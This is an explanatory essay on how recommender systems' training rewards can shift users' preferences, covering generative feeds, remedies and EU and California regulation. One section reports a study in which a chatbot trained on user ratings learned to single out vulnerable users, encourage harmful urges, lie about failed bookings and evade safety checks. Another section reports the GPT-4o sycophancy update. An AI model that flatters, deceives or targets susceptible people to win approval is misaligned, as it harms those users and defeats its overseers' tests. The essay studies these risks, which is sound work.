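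Kuaishou's own goal is longer-term. The OneRec team chose viewing time as the reward partly because it correlates with time spent in the app and with LT7, a seven-day measure, and the team judges new versions by both. Kuaishou is therefore using a quick response as a proxy for continued use, as a service can also do when it sets the weights in a ranking formula. If the proxy is good, people will use the app more, whether or not the model has learned anything about why.

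Engineers could now lengthen the model's horizon by adding later visits to the reward, which would train the whole generator. In the old pipeline, they would have had to change several models. Kuaishou has already trained a policy on return visits, but it could only adjust eight ranking weights. In OneRec, the same reward would influence the choice of individual videos, using a history detailed enough to tell an impressionable viewer from one with fixed tastes. It would still be hard to tell which video brought someone back, because return visits are noisy and a larger model doesn't change that.

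Outsiders would also find such a change harder to notice. X could publish a list of its weights, but a P-Score has no comparable list because the network computes the combination for each person. Engineers could also add a new term for next week's visits while keeping the weights used in training the same.

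## What changes when the system makes the content itself?

A recommender with a catalogue can influence its users only with items that somebody has already made. A system that generates the video, image or text it shows doesn't have this limit. It can tailor an item to one viewer, and a company can train it on the same reward as the ranking. In Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora app, both feeds of AI-made video, users still decided what to make. The closest evidence comes from chatbots, which write a new reply for each person. In simulations, a chatbot trained on users' ratings learned to identify the few users it could influence and treat them differently.

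### Creators adapt to the ranking

Recommenders already shape content indirectly, because the people who make it want an audience. Bucher described this pressure on Facebook's users. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) modeled a similar idea mathematically as the exposure game in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*.

In Hron and colleagues' model, several creators compete for attention while the recommender and its users stay fixed. Each creator chooses a unit-length embedding for her item. The probability that a viewer sees the item depends on how well it matches the viewer's embedding, and is calculated with the same softmax function, including a temperature setting, as in YouTube's REINFORCE system. A creator's payoff is this probability averaged over all viewers. In a Nash equilibrium, no creator can gain exposure by changing only her own item, so Hron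 and colleagues interpret equilibrium content as what the algorithm encourages.

For example, suppose half the viewers want chess, half want cookery, and four creators compete. A chess video has a match score of 1 with chess viewers and 0 with the others. A video that combines the two subjects scores 0.71 with everyone. If all four creators make combined videos, each gets 25 per cent of the exposure. One of them then considers switching to pure chess:

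| Temperature | Her share of chess viewers | Her share of cookery viewers | Her total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | under 0.1% | 43% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 22.5% |

She does better by specializing at the low temperature, because the ranking nearly always shows people their best match. At the high temperature, it often shows them something else, and she does better by staying with the combined video.

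Hron and colleagues prove that when the temperature is high enough, creators gain almost nothing by moving away from content aimed at the average viewer. Exploration is one reason for a high temperature. In this model, it discourages people from making niche content, although engineers might expect it to help niche creators by showing their work more often.

The team also fitted recommenders to film ratings from MovieLens and listening data from LastFM, then simulated 10 or 100 creators. With each dataset, the creators converged on the same content at a temperature of 1. With the film data, embeddings with more dimensions led creators to target men or women more closely.

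These creators know exactly how the recommender works and can place their items wherever they like, which real creators can't do. But real creators do adapt to recommenders. Hron and colleagues cite a 2018 change to Facebook's feed that was followed by more negative political messaging in Poland. An ordinary A/B test is poorly suited to detecting such changes, because creators take time to respond and a company can't easily put them in separate groups without restricting who sees their work.

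A recommender's horizon can also affect what creators make. In the earlier two-video example, a myopic ranker shows video A more, so creators would make more videos like A. A ranker with a long horizon may favour B, which narrows viewers' tastes. Creators would then make more videos like B, even if they didn't know why B was doing well.

A platform may also use exposure to reward creators. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) model a platform funded by advertising. The platform's best algorithm recommends some content that viewers would be better off not watching, because the exposure encourages creators to produce more. This happens even if the platform has complete information, so the bad recommendations aren't mistakes about what viewers like. A platform that made its own content wouldn't need to reward creators in this way.

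### A proposal to edit and create items

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Recommendation*, proposed a system called GeneRec that, unlike the generative recommenders at Kuaishou and YouTube, would produce items as well as choose them. It has three parts:

- An instructor interprets the user's requests and clicks, and decides whether to generate anything. It might do so if she asks, or if she has repeatedly rejected items made by people.
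- An editor adapts an existing item, for example by changing a video's style or cutting it down to the part she would like.
- A creator makes a new item.

The result can go straight to the user or join the catalogue and compete with everything else.

Wang and colleagues tested parts of this on a dataset of 7,895 users and 4,570 short videos. They measured how closely a thumbnail resembled those of videos the user had liked, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The uploaders' thumbnails averaged 0.498, frames selected for each user 0.514, and generated images 0.537. In another test, the editor changed a man's clothes to suit different viewers, giving him a black shirt for a user who seemed to prefer black shirts.

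Generating whole videos worked badly. The results were closer to users' tastes, but faces came out blurred and distorted. Nobody rated the output, so the thumbnail scores measure how closely the thumbnails resemble users' past choices, not whether users enjoyed them more. The video model learned by reconstructing videos users had liked, so its training did not reward it for keeping anyone watching.

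Wang and colleagues list advertisements among the things GeneRec could produce. Ads would suit this approach because they can be as short as a sentence and a picture, and clicks give quick feedback. A company with 20 slogans for running shoes can only choose the best one for each person. A generator could write a new slogan for a man who has just been reading about knee pain, and it could learn from clicks which worries to mention. Training it to maximize clicks over a longer period might restrain it, since Google found that bad ads make people less willing to click later.

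### Feeds of AI-made video

Meta launched Vibes in September 2025 as a feed inside its Meta AI app. Every video in it is AI-made, but users generate the videos or remix ones they find in the feed, as Kumari (2026) explains in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*. By February 2026 Meta was testing a separate app. *Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App*, from Social Media Today, reports that the test was in Brazil and Mexico. Meta cited strong early interest but gave no usage figures.

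OpenAI released its Sora app the same month as Vibes. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to capture the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract. Monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to 1.1 million by February, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, and the product became unavailable on 26 April, according to a notice now attached to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

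OpenAI gave no reason at first. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that the app used too much computing power. Cost would be an even bigger problem for a feed that made a new video for each viewer, because the service couldn't spread the cost of each video over many viewers.

Meta has since launched Pocket, a feed of small games. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*, describes users building the games with AI and exploring those that others have built. The systems differ in how much they control:

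| System | Who decides what to make? | What can the system fit to one person? |
|---|---|---|
| Vibes, Sora app, Pocket | Users, with AI tools | Which finished items to show |
| GeneRec | The system, guided by clicks and requests | The choice of item and its contents |
| Chatbot | The system, in response to a message | The contents of each reply |

For a recommender, Vibes is a catalogue that grows quickly. An image generator that Meta announced in July 2026 goes slightly further, because it "draws on Instagram for social context" (*Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*). That could help it fit an image to the person asking, but it doesn't mean that Meta trains the generator on engagement.

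### What the reward can now change

Choosing from a catalogue limits what a policy can learn to do. OneRec, for example, can show only videos that already exist, while a text generator can produce useful text that nobody has written before. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, although most are nonsense.

This can remove the sacrifice that made changing a viewer costly. In the two-video example, showing B instead of A cost 2 minutes of watching at the first step. Suppose a generator can make a third video, C, that yields 6 minutes like A but narrows taste as much as B, so that matching videos then yield 8:

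A: 6 + 6γ + 6γ²

C: 6 + 8γ + 8γ²

C is now the best choice at any discount factor above zero. Even a recommender that gives later viewing very little weight would gain by narrowing her taste, because doing so does not reduce her viewing today.

The generator might also be able to make a video that holds her attention for 8 minutes without changing her taste. Three of those would total 24 minutes, compared with 22 for C and two matching videos, so maximizing watch time would not lead the system to narrow her taste. Generation therefore gives a system more ways to change people and more ways to satisfy them as they are. Which of these it learns depends on what the reward measures and how real viewers respond.

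Content fitted to one person is also harder to study, because other people may never see it. Outsiders can examine a popular YouTube video, and Milli and colleagues could collect the tweets that Twitter showed their participants. If each viewer gets her own version, researchers would need her copy to know what she saw. Wang and colleagues suggest that a service might delete generated items after viewing to prevent misuse, but this would also delete the evidence of what the service had shown her.

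Third, the same reward can train both the system that makes the content and the system that selects it. A human creator learns from her audience figures, but she also has tastes, a reputation and limits on what she is willing to make. A generator trained on watch time has these restraints only if its developers build them in.

### Chatbots that learn whom to flatter

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests what happens when a text generator is trained on its users' approval. Carroll and Anca Dragan, who both worked on the paper, had earlier studied recommenders that shift users' preferences.

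They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round it talked to simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. Training treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The process then started again with the updated model. There were four kinds of conversation:

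| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful urge, such as gambling | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip or table | Hiding that the booking had failed | To lie, or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

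The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic, so in the therapy conversations the team then varied the proportion of users who were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The rest preferred good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the others appropriate advice.

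In that test, the model could read notes on each user's character, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent. It learned the harmful behaviour faster when the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

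The model needs to identify its targets, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose gameable users rate a harmful reply 9 and other users rate it 2, while both groups rate good advice 5. The harmful reply has the higher expected rating only if the chance that the user is gameable is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, giving everyone the harmful reply would lower the average rating from 5 to 2.14. The model gains only if it finds clues that raise the chance from 2 per cent to more than 43 per cent.

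The obvious safeguards worked poorly. The original model and the one that targeted 2 per cent of users scored no differently on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When another model filtered out conversations it classified as harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer people away from booking.

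A goal of high ratings explains why the same model gave one user sound advice and encouraged another to gamble. By Bennett's standard, the goal is a useful description because it connects behaviour that otherwise looks different. This doesn't show that the model intended harm. When the team let the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

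Williams and colleagues call the model's behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes. They don't claim that the model changed what people wanted. Most of the behaviour arose in conversations of one or two turns, so it didn't require a long horizon. They tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

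The main weakness, as with the simulated recommenders, is that the researchers' instructions determined what users would reward. They defend the set-up by arguing that only a small minority of real people would need to respond this way. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the real people judging their answers. That study makes it more plausible that models can exploit human judges, but it doesn't show that they would find the vulnerable 2 per cent.

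### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training for the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also saw that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse.

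OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-release test for flattery and released the update. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Both the training and the outer loop failed here. The update's training had rewarded users' approval, and the A/B test measured approval too, so the test was unlikely to reveal that approval was a poor guide. Human judgement could have stopped the release, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

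The episode is weaker evidence about cause than the simulation, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't show that the model targeted particular people or changed anyone's lasting preferences. It does show that a company can train on immediate approval, get good test results, and still release something it regrets within days.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if people come to regret being flattered and the company asks them about it later. But if OpenAI measures satisfaction by whether people return, and flattery brings them back, optimizing for the long term could make the problem worse.

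### How far the comparison goes

Williams and colleagues note that recommenders and chatbots can train in similar ways, through repeated deployment or with simulated users. But people tell a chatbot about their health, money and relationships, and may then rate its reply directly. Someone scrolling through videos reveals much less at a time, and a feed has to infer her approval from what she watches or skips. The feed would therefore probably have more trouble finding the people it could influence. A chatbot can also easily test a guess about someone in its next reply, whereas a feed would have to make another video.

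On the other hand, a feed can show someone dozens of items an hour without waiting for a question. It may also gather years of viewing history, which could reveal more about her than a single conversation does. The chatbot evidence makes targeting by a content-generating feed plausible, but it can't establish how often this would occur or how much it would change people.

### Do the old descriptions still fit?

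"Ranking" still describes Vibes, where the feed selects from videos people have made with AI tools. It only partly describes GeneRec, because GeneRec's instructor can send a new item straight to the user without comparing it with anything. Even when a system generates several drafts and ranks them, the order matters less than how it wrote the drafts.

Classification remains a useful concept. In the experiment with favourite colours, as in Cheney-Lippold's account, the system treats a person according to an inferred category that she never chose. But nobody had to define "gameable" as a category or label each user. Training only had to make the model's replies depend on whatever clues predicted higher ratings.

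Seaver's comparison with traps fits a content-generating system better than the idea of ranking does, because a trap contains its maker's knowledge of the prey. Unlike the traps he described, such a system could make new bait for each person and learn from whether it worked. The maker would also be harder to separate from the trap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the platform should count as the author of any video created entirely by its AI. A company that accepted this could no longer say it only sorts other people's work.

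## Can the incentive to change users be removed?

Engineers can remove a recommender's incentive to change its users by altering what counts as reward in training, but the recommender may still change them as a side effect. Keeping the changes that users would welcome is harder, because somebody then has to decide which preferences should count when a person's preferences change over time. Regulators in Europe and California have focused on feed design, and the EU's rule on public disclosure doesn't mention how far into the future a recommender is trained to maximize reward.

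### A shorter horizon

A company can train its recommender without counting later engagement. In the two-video example, the recommender then picks video A, because B's only advantage comes at the later steps.

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues explain when this works. A system can't learn a strategy that takes twenty steps if its training counts rewards only ten steps ahead, and even a quick strategy may not increase total reward within a short horizon. The paper also proves a result about long horizons. Suppose a system can permanently change someone's preferences and then get more reward per step on average than it could have without the change. If the horizon is long enough and later rewards count in full, every optimal policy makes that change. In the two-video example, the averages are 8 and 6 minutes, so choosing B must be optimal over a long enough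 horizon, and three steps are enough.

But a recommender with a short horizon also ignores the viewing time it loses later by influencing users. Suppose a clickbait video holds a viewer for 7 minutes but makes her trust the site less, so that she watches each later video for 5 minutes instead of 6. A myopic recommender chooses the clickbait because an ordinary video would hold her for only 6 minutes. Over three videos, starting with clickbait yields 17 minutes of viewing, while showing only ordinary videos yields 18, so a recommender with a longer horizon would avoid the clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

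Shortening the horizon therefore removes the reward for planned changes to users, but it also removes a reason for restraint. Retraining can still narrow people's interests through a feedback loop.

### Leaving taste out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a more selective remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world's state "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and they call the rest "robust". A person's preferences are delicate, since few people would want an engineer to list the right ones.

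As in Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagram, a recommendation can affect later viewing by more than one route:

recommendation → what the system knows about her → later minutes

recommendation → her taste → later minutes

The route through her taste gives the system an incentive to control it. Farquhar and colleagues remove that route when they calculate the reward, and keep the other one. The value of showing video a becomes

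U(π, a, Z_ā)

Here U is the total reward, π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards, and ā is a default choice. Z_ā is the taste she would have had after the default. The calculation therefore gives the minutes she would watch if the system showed her video a but her taste developed as if it had shown her the default.

Take A as the default, which leaves her taste broad. Video B brings 4 minutes at the first step. At the next two steps the calculation treats her taste as still broad, so the best the system can do is show A for 6 minutes each time. B's total is 4 + 6 + 6 = 16, instead of the 20 that ordinary training would credit, and A's total is still 18. With discounting, the comparison is

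A: 6 + 6γ + 6γ²

B: 4 + 6γ + 6γ²

B is always 2 minutes behind, so no discount factor makes it worthwhile.

A myopic recommender would also have chosen A. To see what the new method adds, suppose the viewer watches another video, D, for 5 minutes, which reveals her existing interest in astronomy. The recommender can then find later videos that she watches for 7 minutes each.

| First video | Minutes at step 1 | Ordinary total | Total with taste held at its default |
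|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| B, which narrows her taste | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| D, which reveals an existing interest | 5 | 19 | 19 |

The myopic recommender picks A, the ordinary long-horizon one picks B, and the path-specific one picks D. The path-specific recommender can still gain by learning about her because that gain doesn't depend on changing her taste.

A path-specific system also responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him, but the path-specific agent calculates as if he will stay where he is, so it takes the long path. If he falls into the river by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, if a friend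 gets a viewer interested in chess, a path-specific recommender can start showing her chess.

### Side effects

In the previous section's example, video C keeps a viewer watching for 6 minutes, like A, but narrows her taste as much as B does. With her taste held at its default, C and A both total 18 minutes. If C kept her watching for 6.1 minutes, the recommender would choose C and narrow her taste, even though it gained nothing from the narrowing.

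The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They think political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already live with influences from many directions. But they also describe a case in which removing the incentive wouldn't protect a user, because the content that most interests her, given her present views, would also radicalize her.

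They tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, changing only the scores that the outer loop used. In one version, they scored each recommender as if readers' interests had never changed. In another, they used the interests readers would have developed under random recommendations, and in a third they assumed that each reader's interest in her favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

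Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Readers' loyalty to the site changed as much as before, as the team intended, since it had classed loyalty as robust. Context swapping slowed the drift in interests at first but eventually increased it. Interests still drifted under every version because the simulated readers always grow fonder of what they see. Their interests drifted somewhat even when the site picked articles at random.

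A real service would find the calculation much harder. To value video D, it would need to know what a viewer would watch after D if her taste were what it would have been after A. No experiment can put her in both situations, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't identify such effects beyond a single step. The service would need to simulate its users and trust the simulator's assumptions. It would also have to observe taste at least partly and decide which parts of a person count as delicate, which they call a complicated ethical decision.

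The path-specific method is milder than the preference-shift penalty, which makes changing people costly. Here, changing them simply earns nothing.

### Asking people what they value

A company could instead reward a recommender based on users' survey answers, perhaps after giving them time to reflect. But by the time users answer, the recommender may already have influenced them.

Suppose a survey at the end of the evening asks a viewer how much she valued each video. With her original, broad taste, she would give A a 6 and the narrower videos (B and those that match it) a 4. Once her taste has narrowed, she would still give A a 6 but would give the others an 8. The totals then depend on which taste does the scoring:

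| Taste used for scoring | A three times | B, then two matching videos |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at the start | 18 | 12 |
| Her taste at each moment | 18 | 20 |
| Her taste at the end | 18 | 24 |

The survey uses her taste at the end, so it favours B by more than counting minutes does. Even if the recommender showed only one video, the survey would favour B, because she would give B an 8 afterwards and A a 6, while counting minutes would favour A.

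Carroll and colleagues reach the same conclusion about any objective that relies on people's final preferences. They call such an objective a "carte blanche" for influence and compare using one to training chatbots on people's judgements of finished replies, which can reward flattery or hiding information. A 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users showed that this can happen outside simulations.

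Surveys can still improve on engagement when people's preferences stay much the same and the feed shows them things they regret watching. A company could wait a month before asking, to catch regrets that take time to form, but viewers whose tastes had permanently changed would still answer according to their new tastes. Since few people answer surveys, the company would probably have to train a model to predict the answers. The recommender might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as OneRec did slightly with predicted views.

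### Which preferences should count?

Choosing between the rows of that table is partly an ethical decision. Carroll and colleagues set out the problem by extending the Markov decision process, which ordinarily uses one reward function to score every outcome. In their version, a person can hold different reward functions at different times, and the system's actions can affect which one she holds.

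If one policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to hold, the system can follow it. Otherwise, the problem is "normatively ambiguous". The two-video example is ambiguous even if the system knows both of her possible tastes perfectly, because three showings of A score higher under her broad taste (18 to 12), while three showings of the narrower video score higher under her narrow taste (24 to 18).

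The numbers also don't determine which preferences to trust, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same mathematics can describe very different cases. Most people would trust a viewer's original preferences if B turned her into a conspiracy theorist, but they might trust her later ones if B gave her a new love of opera.

They compare eight answers:

| Preferences that count | Reason for choosing them | Cost |
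|---|---|---|
| Those she holds at each moment | She is the one having the experience | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | Rewards any change that she comes to approve of |
| Those she starts with | Changing her seems to earn nothing | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown, and may still change her |
| Those she would have developed without the system | People change anyway | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and may still change her |
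| Her present ones, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Rules out influence | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
| Her present ones, for the next response only | The system ignores the future | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that somebody has judged correct | Avoids relying on preferences the system has distorted | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system may still lead her away from the chosen set |
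| All those she could come to hold | Harms no version of her | One version's objection can block a change that the others want |

Scoring a system by someone's initial preferences can reward changing them. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant scored by this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still scored by his original ambition.

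The last row of the table is their own proposal, which allows a system to influence someone only if every version of her would find the result at least as good as having no system. A recommender could introduce her to opera if she would be glad of it both before and after. It could not choose B, because with her broad taste she would consider the result worse than having no recommender. The rule is attractive, but in several of their examples the only way to satisfy it is to do nothing.

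It isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for a feed, since even a random selection influences people. Carroll and colleagues accept that this baseline is hard to define in practice.

They also note that influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot, so a strict rule would defeat the point of using one. A strict rule would interfere less with a video feed, since people mostly don't open it to change themselves. A company could reasonably be strict about politics and body image and more relaxed about music. That is a choice about values, but a company that trains on engagement without considering the matter also makes a value choice, because its reward counts whatever preferences people have at the time.

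### What the law takes a recommender to be

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, defines a recommender much as the critics who studied rankings did. According to *Recommender Systems*, an online guide to the Act, the definition in Article 3 concerns systems that determine the "relative order or prominence" of information. It covers both X's weighted formula and a policy trained on long-term value.

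Article 27 requires platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these must include the criteria that matter most in determining what the service suggests. Platforms must also explain the parameters' relative importance and describe any options for changing them. The law firm Freshfields' guide *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that they needn't describe every parameter. Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

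Article 27 doesn't expressly require a platform to publish its training objective or horizon. If one service trained its feed on the next click and another on return visits over 60 days, both could truthfully tell users that recommendations depend on what they have watched and for how long. A lawyer might argue that the training objective makes some criteria more important than others, so the explanation should mention it. Even on that reading, a platform might describe the objective in general terms without giving a number of days.

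Regulators can learn more than the public. According to Freshfields, the largest platforms must give regulators and approved researchers access to data and undergo annual outside audits. Under Articles 34 and 35, these platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create, and the European Commission has used those duties against TikTok.

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission thinks TikTok neither assessed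 this risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it.

A myopic ranker could produce this effect, and the Commission's announcement doesn't mention how far ahead TikTok's recommender optimizes. An advantage of the legal approach is that the Commission doesn't have to establish whether the harm comes from a learned strategy or from an unrewarded feedback loop, because a duty to reduce harm applies in both cases.

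Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* lists the changes the Commission has in mind:

- relying more on what users explicitly say they prefer
- no longer using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- making the controls easier to find and use
- testing the algorithm regularly

According to the Commission, TikTok's feed currently gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit requests to see less of something. Removing viewing time as an input would change what the feed responds to, but an incentive to change users would remain if TikTok trained the feed on return visits. Explicit preferences are better evidence of what someone wants now, though a feed can influence them too.

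The Commission's earlier cases were mostly about the features around the recommender. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings about TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications as well as its personalized recommendations, and in July it reached similar conclusions about Facebook and Instagram. In September a Commission spokesperson told reporters that neither company had offered enough to close the cases (Eunews, 2026). All these findings are preliminary, but if the Commission confirms the November one, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that lasting reform needs binding design rules as well as individual cases.

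### A mirror in California

California's Senate Bill 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. A newer law, Assembly Bill 1709, bars features such as autoplay and displays of recommended content for children under 16, and TikTok complains that the ban applies even when parents approve.

The companies challenged SB 976, arguing that choosing posts is a form of speech protected by the US Constitution. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the case continues. He reasoned that the feeds don't express the companies' own views because they follow users' behaviour. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* quotes his comparison of a feed to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He also used the phrase "dumb pipes". *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* (Field, 2026) reports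 that he refused again later that month.

The mirror comparison treats a recommender as passive, which describes a myopic ranker better than a policy trained on long-term value. In the two-video example, a mirror would show the viewer A, which she already prefers, while the long-term policy shows her B because she will watch more after B has changed her. The judge's conclusion might still hold under a more accurate description, since choosing B for the extra minutes doesn't express an opinion either.

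In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that SB 976 violates teenagers' own right to receive speech. Google, Meta and TikTok sued over AB 1709 on 4 November. According to *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), both laws are due to take effect on 1 January, and an appeals court will probably hear the SB 976 case in the spring.

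### Publishing the reward

Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed "reward reports", a form of disclosure that would suit reinforcement learning better than a list of parameters. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argues that before deploying a system, developers should document what it optimizes and what feedback it learns from. The reports would build on "model cards", which describe a trained model's performance, and "datasheets", which describe its data, by adding the objective. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also presents the proposal.

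A useful report on a recommender would state the reward, the horizon and the discount factor, and whether the company had checked for changes in users' tastes. Chen and colleagues published the horizon for YouTube's REINFORCE system but not the exact reward.

A report that covered only training could still mislead. Kuaishou trains OneRec on responses to single videos but judges new versions partly by a seven-day measure of use, so the report would also need to cover the tests the company uses to decide which versions to keep. Even then, it would describe the objective the engineers set, which may differ from what the policy learned. If readers knew that a feed was rewarded for return visits over 60 days, they would know to look for changes in users over that period, but they would still need data on those users to find them.
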